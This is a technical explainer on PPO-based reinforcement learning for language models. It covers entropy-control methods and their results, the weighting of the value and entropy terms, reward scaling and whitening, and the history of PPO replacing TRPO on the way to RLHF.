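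Jin and colleagues tested the role of positive advantages by training on only some of the tokens. Entropy was 0.015 nats when they left out tokens with negative advantages and 0.88 nats when they left out tokens with positive advantages. Both runs were slightly less accurate in mathematics than normal training, at 42.3% and 42.7% against 45.0%, so both groups of tokens are useful. The clip also affects entropy, because it cuts off some of these updates. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves both effects in its title for random rewards.

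### Explicit bonuses against other controls

Several newer methods act on the tokens that cause entropy collapse instead of rewarding entropy everywhere. Cui and colleagues propose Clip-Cov, which removes the gradient of some of the tokens that contribute most to the covariance, and KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty to such tokens. Jin and colleagues reduce the weight of all tokens with positive advantages when entropy is below a target and increase it when entropy is above the target. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage, which strengthens the learning signal at positions where the policy is uncertain.

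Jin and colleagues compared these methods with the adaptive bonus. They sampled 64 answers to each problem and recorded the average accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct answer. The last column covers coding and instruction following, which were not part of training.

| Method | Entropy (nats) | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, solved at least once | Other tasks, average accuracy |
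|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without entropy control | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.20 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 19.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 19.5% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 19.2% |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 20.5% |
| Reweighted positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 19.4% |

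In mathematics, higher entropy made little difference to average accuracy but was associated with more problems solved at least once, as one would expect if entropy mainly preserves variety. On the other tasks, the run without any entropy control had the best average. The explicit bonus was competitive in mathematics at one target but not at the other. Its two settings differed by 2.3 points, nearly as much as the best and worst methods in the table. A fixed weight is even harder to choose because, as Jin and colleagues note, a small one has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise rapidly.

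The bonus more clearly improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its correctness. Ordinary GRPO training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. Small fixed bonuses, with weights of 0.001 and 0.002, reduced this overconfidence, and a negative weight made it worse.

Results for the newer methods vary between studies. The verl library's *Recipe* documentation (2025) reports that KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, KL-Cov had lower average accuracy than uncontrolled GRPO. *Reasoning with Exploration* found that its own entropy term worked better than an ordinary bonus, although overall entropy still declined during training. *Addressing Performance Saturation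 for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reports that its method beat earlier ones. The method rejects some samples to shift the distribution of advantages, which lets the developer choose how entropy changes over the run.

Too much entropy is also harmful. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which randomness overwhelms the learning signal, and *SCOPE-RL* (2025) found that performance peaked at an intermediate level of entropy. But the best level may differ between methods. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy almost to zero early in training, and the model still scored 71% on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems. A Clip-Cov run at the same model size fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew to the length limit and almost none gave a final result in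 the required format.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training runs, prefers Clip-Cov to a general entropy bonus but reports that Clip-Cov didn't prevent every collapse. In some of its runs, low entropy meant the model was concentrating on good answers. In another, entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated without a trend. The paper therefore advises developers to read entropy together with validation results.

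## How are the three terms weighted and combined?

The three terms of the combined objective have different units. The clipped term is a ratio times an advantage, so it has the same unit as the reward. The value loss is in squared units of reward, and the entropy is in nats regardless of the reward's unit. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ scale the value loss and the entropy relative to the clipped term. How much the choice of coefficients matters depends on which network weights each term trains.

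### When the weights matter

If the policy and the critic share a network, each shared weight receives the sum of the three terms' gradients, and $c_1$ scales the value loss's contribution to that sum.

For the first token of the three-token response, the critic predicted 0.2 and the target was 0.956. If the value head has a weight of 0.5 on one shared feature, the value loss pushes that feature up with a strength of $2 \times 0.756 \times 0.5 = 0.756$, multiplied by $c_1$. Suppose the clipped term pushes the same feature down with a strength of 0.3. At $c_1 = 0.1$ the total is −0.22, so the feature goes down, which improves the clipped term. At $c_1 = 1$ the total is +0.46, so the feature goes up, which improves the critic's prediction but makes the clipped term worse.

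If the networks are separate, $c_1$ only multiplies the critic's own gradient. With plain gradient descent this would amount to changing the critic's learning rate, but most projects use the Adam optimizer, which largely cancels it. Huang and colleagues, in their 2023 account of OpenAI's first code for training on human preferences, write out Adam's update. Without its corrections for early steps, it is

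$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $m$ a running average of the gradient and $v$ a running average of its square. The $\varepsilon$ here is a small constant unrelated to the clip range. If $c_1$ falls from 1 to 0.1, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both shrink to a tenth and the step stays the same, provided that $\sqrt{v}$ is still much larger than $\varepsilon$. The same cancellation applies to the value head of a shared network, because the other two terms don't train its weights. In that design $c_1$ mainly affects the shared layers.

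Limiting the size of the gradient can make $c_1$ matter again. Stable Baselines, a library derived from OpenAI's code, adds the three terms into one loss and then limits the combined norm (length) of all the gradients. OpenAI's own version sets this limit to 0.5 by default, in *ppo2.py*. Suppose the policy's gradient has a norm of 0.3 and the critic's has a norm of 4 before weighting. At $c_1 = 0.1$, the combined norm is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$, so the code leaves the gradients unchanged. At $c_1 = 1$, it is about 4.01, so the code divides every gradient, including the policy's, by about 8.

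Adam would also cancel this division if it were the same at every step, but in practice it varies. A batch on which the critic is badly wrong therefore has less weight in the policy's running average than one on which the critic is accurate, even when the two networks share no parameters.

Unlike the value coefficient, the entropy coefficient always affects the policy's weights, whether or not the critic shares them. In the example of the Australian capital, the expected policy gradient on the logits is −0.18 for "Sydney", +0.21 for "Canberra" and −0.03 for "Melbourne". At $c_2 = 0.01$, the entropy bonus adds −0.0023, +0.0009 and +0.0014 respectively. This is about 1% of the policy gradient for "Sydney" and 5% for "Melbourne", where the bonus opposes the policy gradient.

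InstructGPT's training had a fourth weight that matters for the same reason. The code multiplied the gradient of the pretraining term by 27.8 before adding it to the PPO gradient for the same policy parameters. The critic was a separate network with its own learning rate.

Some software doesn't combine the terms into a single loss. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the documentation for a teaching version of the algorithm, lists separate learning rates for the policy (0.0003) and the value function (0.001), and no setting for $c_1$ or $c_2$. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, which covers an open library for language models, describes value training as a separate step.

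### A full calculation

The three-token response had advantages of 0.756, 0.48 and 0.4. Suppose that after a few gradient steps the probability ratios are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.9, with a clip range of 0.2. The second ratio is too high, so the minimum uses 1.2 in its place:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{1.1 \times 0.756 + 1.2 \times 0.48 + 0.9 \times 0.4}{3} = \frac{0.832 + 0.576 + 0.360}{3} \approx 0.589.$$

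The mean squared error of the critic was 0.321. If the policy's entropy averages 1.5 nats over the three positions, then with $c_1 = 0.1$ and $c_2 = 0.01$ the objective is

$$0.589 - 0.1 \times 0.321 + 0.01 \times 1.5 = 0.589 - 0.032 + 0.015 = 0.572.$$

The calculation leaves out whitening and keeps the critic's predictions at their old values, although in a real run they would have changed along with the policy. Optimizers normally minimize, so the code reverses all the signs and returns a loss of −0.572.

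The second token's clipped term is constant, so it has no gradient, but its value error and entropy still have gradients. The entropy bonus can therefore keep changing this token's probability after clipping has removed the reward's influence, and so can the value loss if the policy and value function share a network.

The total is a poor measure of how well training is going. At the first step on this batch, when every ratio was 1, the clipped term was the mean advantage, 0.545. A better critic would have given smaller advantages and a lower total, though the policy would have been no worse.

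### Changing the scale of the reward

If the reward model's scores and the critic's predictions are scaled by the same factor, the advantages change by that factor and the squared errors by its square, while the entropy stays the same.

| Reward scale | Clipped term | Value term | Entropy term | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0589 | −0.0003 | +0.015 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 0.589 | −0.032 | +0.015 | 0.572 |
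| 10 | 5.89 | −3.21 | +0.015 | 2.70 |

From the smallest reward scale to the largest, the entropy term falls from 25% of the clipped term to about 0.25%, while the value term rises from 0.5% of the clipped term to 54%. To keep the original balance after multiplying the rewards by 10, a developer would have to divide $c_1$ by 10 and multiply both $c_2$ and the KL coefficient $\beta$ by 10.

Copying a coefficient from one project to another is risky because reward scales can differ. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the mean and variance of their reward model's scores. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, which fixes the mean but not the scale. The same $c_2$ could therefore give a strong entropy bonus with one of Stiennon and colleagues' reward models and a weak one with another.

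When the policy and critic are separate networks, Adam cancels most of the effect of rescaling the rewards on the size of their updates. Rescaling still changes the balance between the policy loss and the entropy bonus, and it can affect the policy through any joint limit on the two networks' gradients. If the rewards are ten times larger, the critic also needs more steps to reach the larger predictions, because Adam's steps don't grow with the error.

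### Published settings

The table compares the original experiments with OpenAI's code, its early language-model projects and the documentation of Swift, an open library for fine-tuning language models. A blank means the source doesn't give the value.

| Source | Clip range | Inner epochs | $\gamma$ | $\lambda$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues, robots, 2017 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | No effect | No bonus |
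| Schulman and colleagues, Atari, 2017 | 0.1, falling to 0 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.01 |
| *ppo2.py*, defaults | 0.2 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, paper, 2019 | | 4 | 1 | | | |
| Code for the 2019 paper, as described by Huang and colleagues | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | | | |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | | 4 | 1 | 0.95 | | |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Swift, defaults | 0.2 | | 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | |

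In the robot experiments, $c_1$ had no effect because the policy and the critic were separate networks. A clip range of 0.2 scored better there than 0.1 or 0.3. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also uses 0.2.

The papers from the three language-model projects don't give $c_1$ or $c_2$, so readers can't reconstruct the full objective from them. Ziegler and colleagues give the most detail, saying that they used OpenAI's PPO2 code with "default values for the other parameters". If those were the defaults now in *ppo2.py*, $c_1$ was 0.5 and the entropy bonus was off. But their released code was a separate program and could have had its own defaults, so the cells are blank.

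A practical reason for raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 1 is that discounting shrinks the final score at earlier tokens. At 0.99, a score at the end of a 48-token summary would count only 62% as much at the first token. Over 1,000 tokens, a length InstructGPT's responses could reach, it would shrink to almost nothing.

The number of gradient steps depends on how the code divides the batch as well as on the number of inner epochs. The InstructGPT runs made one pass over each batch of 512 responses but split it into eight minibatches, so they took eight steps, while Ziegler and colleagues took four steps in four passes. The Atari runs took 12 steps and the robot runs at least 320. The TRL configuration file, which a user has posted as *ppo config*, defaults to four passes, as in Ziegler and colleagues' runs.

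### Whitening

Whitening the advantages removes the scale of the reward from the clipped term. The three advantages become 1.38, −0.43 and −0.95 at every scale in the earlier table. A given $c_2$ then has much the same effect in every project. Whitening doesn't remove the reward scale from the value loss, because the value targets use the advantages before whitening. If the rewards grow by a factor of 10, the value term still grows by a factor of 100, while the clipped term doesn't change.

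Whitening can also change which tokens have their gradients zeroed by the clip. In the full calculation, the second token had a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.3, so it had no gradient. After whitening, its advantage is negative, so the minimum is the unclipped product, and the gradient pushes the token's probability back down. The clipped term as a whole falls from 0.589 to 0.035, although the individual tokens now have larger gradients. It would be exactly zero at the first step on any batch, because every ratio is then 1 and whitened advantages average zero.

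Late in training, the responses to a prompt become similar and their advantages become small. If the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.05, whitening multiplies them by 20. This keeps the policy learning from small differences, but it also amplifies the noise in them. Without whitening, the clipped term would weaken relative to the entropy bonus, even at a constant $c_2$.

OpenAI's 2019 code whitened the rewards too, before computing the advantages. According to Huang and colleagues, it did so separately for each minibatch and then added the original mean back. A token's reward $R$ becomes

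$$R' = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{R}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the tokens in the minibatch. The first part rescales the score and the KL charges together, so it leaves their balance alone. It also steadies the value loss, which advantage whitening doesn't do.

The second part gives every token the same extra reward or penalty. In the three-token example, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 become −0.37, −0.37 and 1.75. The total is still 1, but the first two tokens now carry a penalty that came from neither the reward model nor the KL penalty. This did little harm in the 2019 style tasks, because the code always generated 24 tokens and every response got the same total adjustment. If lengths vary and $\sigma$ is below 1, the adjustment penalizes each additional token when $\mu$ is positive, as in the example,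 and rewards each one when $\mu$ is negative. Swift and *ppo config* both leave reward whitening off by default.

### A factor of one half

OpenAI's code multiplies the 2017 paper's squared error by 0.5, as shown by a line quoted in a developer's question (reposted in Lightrun's *IN PPO, clipping the value loss with max is OK?*). This factor is commonly used because it cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating a square.

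The factor of ½ also halves the effective value of $c_1$, so the default of 0.5 in *ppo2.py* corresponds to 0.25 in the paper's formula. In the full calculation, the value term would be 0.016 instead of 0.032, and the objective would be 0.588. The paper gives $c_1 = 1$ for Atari but doesn't indicate whether the code for those runs included the factor, so the effective weight may have been either 1 or 0.5. This difference matters for a shared network, where it changes how far the critic's errors move the policy, but it would have little effect on separate networks trained with Adam.

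### Averaging by token or by response

Schulman and colleagues average the objective over timesteps. Because their training data came in segments of fixed length, averaging within each segment first would have given the same result. The same is true of the 24-token continuations used in 2019. When responses differ in length, averaging over all tokens gives a different result from averaging within each response first.

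Suppose a batch contains a good response of 10 tokens, each with an advantage of +1, and a bad response of 40 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. Averaging by token gives each of the 50 tokens a weight of 0.02, and the clipped term at the first step is −0.6. Averaging by response takes the mean within each response and then the mean of the two, which gives 0. Each token now has a weight of 0.05 in the short response and 0.0125 in the long one, so a token in the short response counts four times as much. If the responses had 10 and 1,000 tokens, it would count 100 times as much.

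The policy gradient weights every token equally, regardless of response length, and the token average preserves this equal weighting within a batch. The response average divides each response's contribution by its length, so the update discourages each token of a long bad answer less than each token of a short one. But with the token average, a few very long responses can supply most of the gradient, which then depends on only a few scores because each response has just one.

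The choice of averaging method also affects how $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight the terms. If the code averages the clipped term by response but the entropy by token, the balance between them depends on the mix of response lengths in the batch, even though the coefficients are constant.

Gradient accumulation can also weight tokens unequally without anyone intending it. To save memory, the reproduction by Huang and colleagues can split a minibatch into micro-batches and accumulate their gradients before taking a step. This makes no difference when all responses are the same length. But if one micro-batch has 100 tokens and another has 900, and the code averages the loss within each before combining them, a token in the first has nine times the weight of a token in the second. Dividing each micro-batch's summed loss by the full 1,000 tokens gives every token equal weight.

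## Why was this objective carried over from robotics and games?

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues designed PPO as a simpler substitute for trust region policy optimization (TRPO). OpenAI chose PPO for its first language project two years later, partly because of its results on robots and games, and probably also because the code and people were already there.

### The method PPO replaced

TRPO starts from a guarantee. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that, with exact advantages, the expected discounted reward $\eta$ of a new policy satisfies

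$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\right), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L$ is the old policy's expected reward plus the gain that the unclipped surrogate predicts, and $A_{\max}$ is the size of the largest advantage. If every update maximizes the right-hand side, the policy never gets worse.

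The penalty is too severe to use as it stands. With a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ is about 40,000 times the largest advantage. The bound can then promise an improvement only if the KL divergence stays below about 0.00003 in every state, which would make training extremely slow. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit on the average divergence:

$$\text{maximize } \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\right] \le \delta.$$

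The robot experiments of 2015 used $\delta = 0.01$, several hundred times what the guarantee could cover.

To solve this problem, TRPO approximates the surrogate by a linear function of the weights and the KL divergence by a quadratic one. If $g$ is the gradient of the surrogate and $F$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence, the best change to the weights is

$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g.$$

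The weights move a long way in directions that hardly affect the policy's probabilities and only a little in directions that affect them strongly.

Suppose a policy that outputs "heads" or "tails" has a single weight, the logit of "heads". $F$ is then $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "heads". At $p = 0.5$, a limit of 0.01 allows the logit to change by 0.28, which raises $p$ to 0.57. At $p = 0.99$, it allows a change of 1.42, which could lower $p$ to 0.96. The true divergence in the second case is 0.017, which exceeds the limit because the quadratic is only an approximation. TRPO therefore ends each update with a line search, which shortens the step until the true divergence is within the limit.

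$F$ is enormous even for a small network. The network that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari in 2015 had 33,500 weights, so its $F$ would have had 1.1 billion entries. TRPO uses the conjugate gradient algorithm, which needs only products of $F$ with vectors, so it never has to store the matrix. Schulman and colleagues report that this algorithm and the line search together take only slightly more computation than the gradient does.

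The limit also worked better than a fixed penalty on the harder robot tasks. TRPO produced hopping and walking gaits, but a related method with a fixed penalty coefficient produced none that moved the robots forward.

The case for PPO in 2017 was mainly that it was simpler than TRPO and compatible with more network designs and training methods. Schulman and colleagues described TRPO as relatively complicated and as incompatible with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network on each pass, and with a network shared by the policy and the critic. They didn't explain the incompatibilities. Dropout is probably a problem because the same weights give different probabilities on each pass, so the measured divergence isn't zero even when the weights haven't changed. A shared network is probably a problem because training the critic also changes the policy, outside the step that TRPO limits.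 OpenAI's announcement of PPO adds that TRPO doesn't combine easily with auxiliary losses, which are extra training terms for other tasks.

PPO removes the constraint and instead clips the probability ratio inside the objective. An ordinary optimizer such as Adam can then maximize the objective, and developers can add other losses to it.

### The 2017 experiments

Schulman and colleagues first compared several ways of limiting the update on seven robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained each version on each task for one million timesteps with three random seeds. The alternatives to clipping were penalties on the KL divergence from the old policy, with either a fixed or an adaptive coefficient. The adaptive coefficient doubled after an update whose divergence was more than 1.5 times a target, and halved after one whose divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5. They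 scaled the scores on each task so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

| Limit on the update | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.39 |
| Clip | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Every kind of limit did much better than no limit, although the average score of −0.39 without one depends heavily on the half cheetah task. If the other six tasks had averaged 0.5, the half cheetah score would have had to be about −5.7 to give that average.

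The evidence for choosing the clip over a KL penalty is weaker. The best clip setting beat the best adaptive penalty by 0.08, but the three clip settings differed by up to 0.12, and the widest clip range did worse than the best setting of either penalty. The paper gives no error bars for these averages. A KL penalty was also workable elsewhere. Schulman and colleagues mention concurrent work in which Heess and colleagues used the adaptive version to train three-dimensional robots.

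The comparison provides no evidence about how to weight the value loss or the entropy bonus, because these runs used separate policy and value networks and no entropy bonus.

In a second comparison on robots, PPO beat TRPO and four other methods on almost all tasks. PPO used $\epsilon = 0.2$, the best setting from the first comparison, and the other methods were also tuned. The comparison tested whole programs, so part of PPO's lead may have come from the additions that Engstrom and colleagues later found in OpenAI's code. In a further set of tasks, humanoid robots had to run, steer and get up from the ground. The training code for these tasks also adjusted the learning rate according to a target KL divergence, so the clip was not the only restraint on the updates.

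The Atari experiments did use all three terms. They compared PPO with advantage actor-critic (A2C) and ACER on 49 games, with three trials per game. A2C trains a policy and a critic without the clip. ACER also stores old experience and trains on it repeatedly, correcting for changes in the policy since the experience was collected.

| Games won, by average reward | A2C | ACER | PPO | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
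| Over all of training | 1 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Over the last 100 episodes | 1 | 28 | 19 | 1 |

PPO usually learned faster, but ACER more often had the better policy at the end. Counting wins also leaves out the margins, which were sometimes huge. On Kangaroo, PPO finished with an average of 9,929 points and ACER with 50, while on Gopher, ACER finished with 37,802 and PPO with 2,933.

In their reported Atari results, Schulman and colleagues tried only one pair of weights for the value loss and the entropy bonus. They took the entropy bonus from earlier work, and said the combined loss was required when the policy and the critic share a network. So when the language projects adopted the full objective, the clip was the only one of its three terms that Schulman and colleagues had tested separately in the 2017 paper.

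OpenAI favored PPO for its simplicity. In its announcement, the company described ACER as far more complicated and only marginally better on Atari. It called PPO its "default reinforcement learning algorithm", citing PPO's ease of use and good performance.

### The path to language models

Training from human preferences began with algorithms other than PPO. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), published a month before the PPO paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behavior. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and trained a policy on the reward model's scores, using A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots.

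"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used policy-gradient methods, the family that includes A2C, TRPO and PPO, because they could cope with a reward model that kept changing as new comparisons came in. It kept settings that had worked well on ordinary tasks but adjusted TRPO's entropy bonus. TRPO relies on its trust region to preserve exploration, and the paper explains that this may not preserve enough when the reward changes. The bonus was meant to keep the policy exploring, since a policy that had settled on one behavior might need to abandon it when the reward model changed.

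PPO then became widely available inside and outside OpenAI. The company published its PPO code, including PPO2, a GPU version that ran about three times as fast as the earlier version on Atari. It also used PPO to train its agents for the video game Dota 2. When Ziegler and colleagues applied reward learning to text in 2019, they used PPO2 with mostly default values.

The recipe for language models combined PPO, which came from robotics and games, with a KL penalty against the reference model, which came from earlier work on generating sequences. Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from two papers by Jaques and colleagues, one on music and one on dialogue, which used forms of Q-learning. Q-learning learns to predict the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy's probabilities directly.

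Stiennon and colleagues described their work as most similar to that of Ziegler and colleagues, but with larger models, better-supervised labelers and a separate critic. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they followed both papers for InstructGPT.

The reason Christiano and colleagues gave later became less relevant. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during PPO in the runs that kept collecting human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected judgments in large batches between rounds of training and kept the reward model fixed during each PPO run.

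PPO's advantages over TRPO also applied only in part. Ziegler and colleagues shared a network between the policy and the critic, but turned dropout off when training the policy. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate critic, as did the InstructGPT project, so neither needed an algorithm that allowed sharing. However, InstructGPT's pretraining term was an auxiliary loss, which was easy to combine with PPO.

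#### What the authors state and what is inference

The language papers state which algorithm they used and whose work they followed, but their methods sections don't explain the choice of PPO over other reinforcement-learning methods. Convenience probably played a part, because the work on PPO, human preferences and language models involved many of the same people. Alec Radford was an author of the PPO paper, the PPO2 code, the GPT-2 language model and the first two language papers. Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences and all three language papers. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

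A familiar algorithm also made debugging easier. Ziegler and colleagues report that runs with continuous data collection were hard to debug, because a bug in the data collection, the reward model or the policy training would break the whole process. Code that already worked on other tasks left them fewer possible causes to check.

None of the three papers compares PPO with another policy-gradient method in its main experiments. Ziegler and colleagues came closest when they tested how near PPO got to the best possible result. For a 124-million-parameter model and a known reward, they sampled many continuations from the original model and reweighted them to estimate the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. PPO's reward was clearly below this estimate after two million continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap. This shows that PPO could find good policies for text,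 but a simpler method might have found them too.

The other comparisons were with models trained in different ways. Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO's summaries with those of supervised models and with human-written references. InstructGPT was compared with GPT-3, with and without a carefully written prompt, with the supervised model, and with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks. These experiments tested whether training on human preferences helps, and it did. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. These results are a good reason to reuse the whole method, but they can't show which parts of it were necessary.

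Expense may explain the missing comparison with other algorithms. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summarization model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues cite time and expense as their reason for omitting a different baseline, a supervised model trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality human demonstrations.

### What changed with text

Text differs from robots and games in several ways that affect the case for PPO.

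| | Simulated robots | Atari games | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random weights | Random weights | Pretrained language model |
| Possible actions | Continuous joint forces | Up to 18 controller inputs | 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 |
| Reward | At every step | During play, sometimes delayed | One score per response, plus KL penalties |
| Next state | Computed by a physics simulator | Computed by the game | The old text plus the new token |

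No experiment in the language papers isolates the effect of these differences, so the following judgments are inferences from how the algorithms work.

Starting from a pretrained policy strengthens the case for some limit on updates. If a robot policy collapses, developers can start again from random weights in a cheap simulation, but a language model that collapses loses abilities that took an expensive pretraining run to acquire. Developers can still return to a saved copy.

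But the same starting point weakens the case for the clip, because developers train a pretrained model with much smaller weight updates. In the robot experiments of 2017, the optimizer took 320 steps on each batch at a learning rate of 0.0003. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so a weight could move by roughly 0.096 per batch. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the optimizer took four steps at a learning rate of 0.0000141, so a weight could move by about 0.000056, some 1,700 times less. This comparison exaggerates the difference in behavior, since tiny changes to hundreds of millions of weights can add up to a large change in the output. Still, training without a limit was a far harsher test in the robot experiments than it would have been in these language tasks.

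Pretraining also weakens the case for the entropy bonus, because the model's responses are varied from the start.

The critic is less necessary when each response gets a single reward. The original version of PPO collected experience in segments of 128 timesteps for Atari and 2,048 for most of the robot tasks. A segment could end in the middle of a game, so the critic's prediction at that point was used in place of the rewards still to come. A language model normally finishes its response within the batch, and the reward model scores it, so the critic doesn't need to predict any later reward.

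The critic must still divide credit among the tokens, which is harder with only one reward. A robot that stumbles loses reward almost at once, which gives the critic evidence about the actions just before. In a 48-token summary, an error at the fifth token affects only the final score, which also reflects everything else in the summary. A critic that could learn to locate such errors would be more useful for text than for robots, but text provides less evidence to learn from.

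The use of a single reward per response probably strengthens the case for clipping slightly. All the tokens in a response depend on the same score, so if the reward model rates the response too high, repeated passes over the batch tend to push all of its tokens in the same wrong direction. Clipping limits the effect of this error by limiting each batch's influence until new responses arrive.

The large number of possible tokens makes PPO more practical than TRPO. To measure the KL divergence exactly, TRPO needs the old policy's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. A batch of 512 summaries with 75 tokens each has 38,400 positions. At two bytes per probability, the full distributions would take up about 3.9 gigabytes. PPO needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, which take up about 77 kilobytes. TRPO could recompute the distributions instead of storing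 them, but that would require extra passes through the model.

The saving has a drawback, because the ratio of one sampled token contains little information about the other 50,256. The robot policies of 2017 sampled each joint force from a normal distribution. When an update moves the mean of such a distribution, it changes the probability density of almost every possible force, so the ratio of nearly any sample will change too. In text, a sampled token's ratio can stay the same while the probabilities of other tokens shift. The large vocabulary therefore makes PPO's convenience more valuable, but it also weakens the argument that clipping keeps the new policy close to the old one.

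Known transitions further weaken the case for the critic. A state is just the text so far, so a program can return to any point in a response. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues described a "vine" method for TRPO that uses this ability where a simulator allows it. The method returns to a chosen state, tries several actions, and follows each one to see what reward results. The differences between these rewards estimate the advantages directly, with much less noise than a single run gives.

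In their Atari tests, vine scored higher than ordinary TRPO on two of seven games, lower on four and the same on Pong, but each score came from a single run. Vine also requires a lot of sampling for text. Four continuations from every position in a 48-token summary would add about 4,500 tokens, over 90 times the summary's length. Trying every possible action, as Schulman and colleagues suggest for small action sets, would be impractical with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

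Branching only at the prompt, as GRPO does, is much cheaper, though every token in a response then gets the same credit.

The case for the clip is the same whether or not the transitions are known. PPO doesn't require a model of a robot's physics, because the old and new policies act in the same environment. The probability that a given action leads to a fall is the same under both policies, so it cancels in the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old policy's.

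## How often does the clip act in language-model training?

In measurements published in 2023 and 2024, the clip acted on at most a few percent of tokens, and removing it did little harm. The clip matters more when developers take many steps on each batch or generate the text with an outdated copy of the model.

### What moves a ratio out of range

For a small update, the change in a token's log-probability is roughly the change in the weights multiplied by the gradient:

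$$\log r_t \approx \Delta\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the difference between the current weights and those of the policy in the ratio's denominator. It grows with the learning rate and the number of steps between the two. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a ratio leaves the clip range when its logarithm rises above 0.18 or falls below −0.22.

Suppose each gradient step raises the log-probability of one token by 0.02. With four steps on a fresh batch, the ratio is only 1.06 when the optimizer computes the fourth, and it would take ten steps to pass 1.2. At ten times the learning rate, a single step brings the ratio to 1.22, so the clip can act from the second step. Stale samples have a similar effect. If the copy of the model that generated the text is 16 steps behind and its probabilities are in the denominator, the ratio is already 1.38 before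 the first step. With one step per batch on fresh samples, the ratio is always 1, so the clip has no effect.

### A setting in the optimizer

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's 2019 TensorFlow code in PyTorch and measured how often the clip acted. To compare the two versions, they recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from an original run and reused them in PyTorch. The table shows the state after two epochs.

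| | TensorFlow's Adam | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip fraction | 0.46% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Approximate KL divergence between old and new policy | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |

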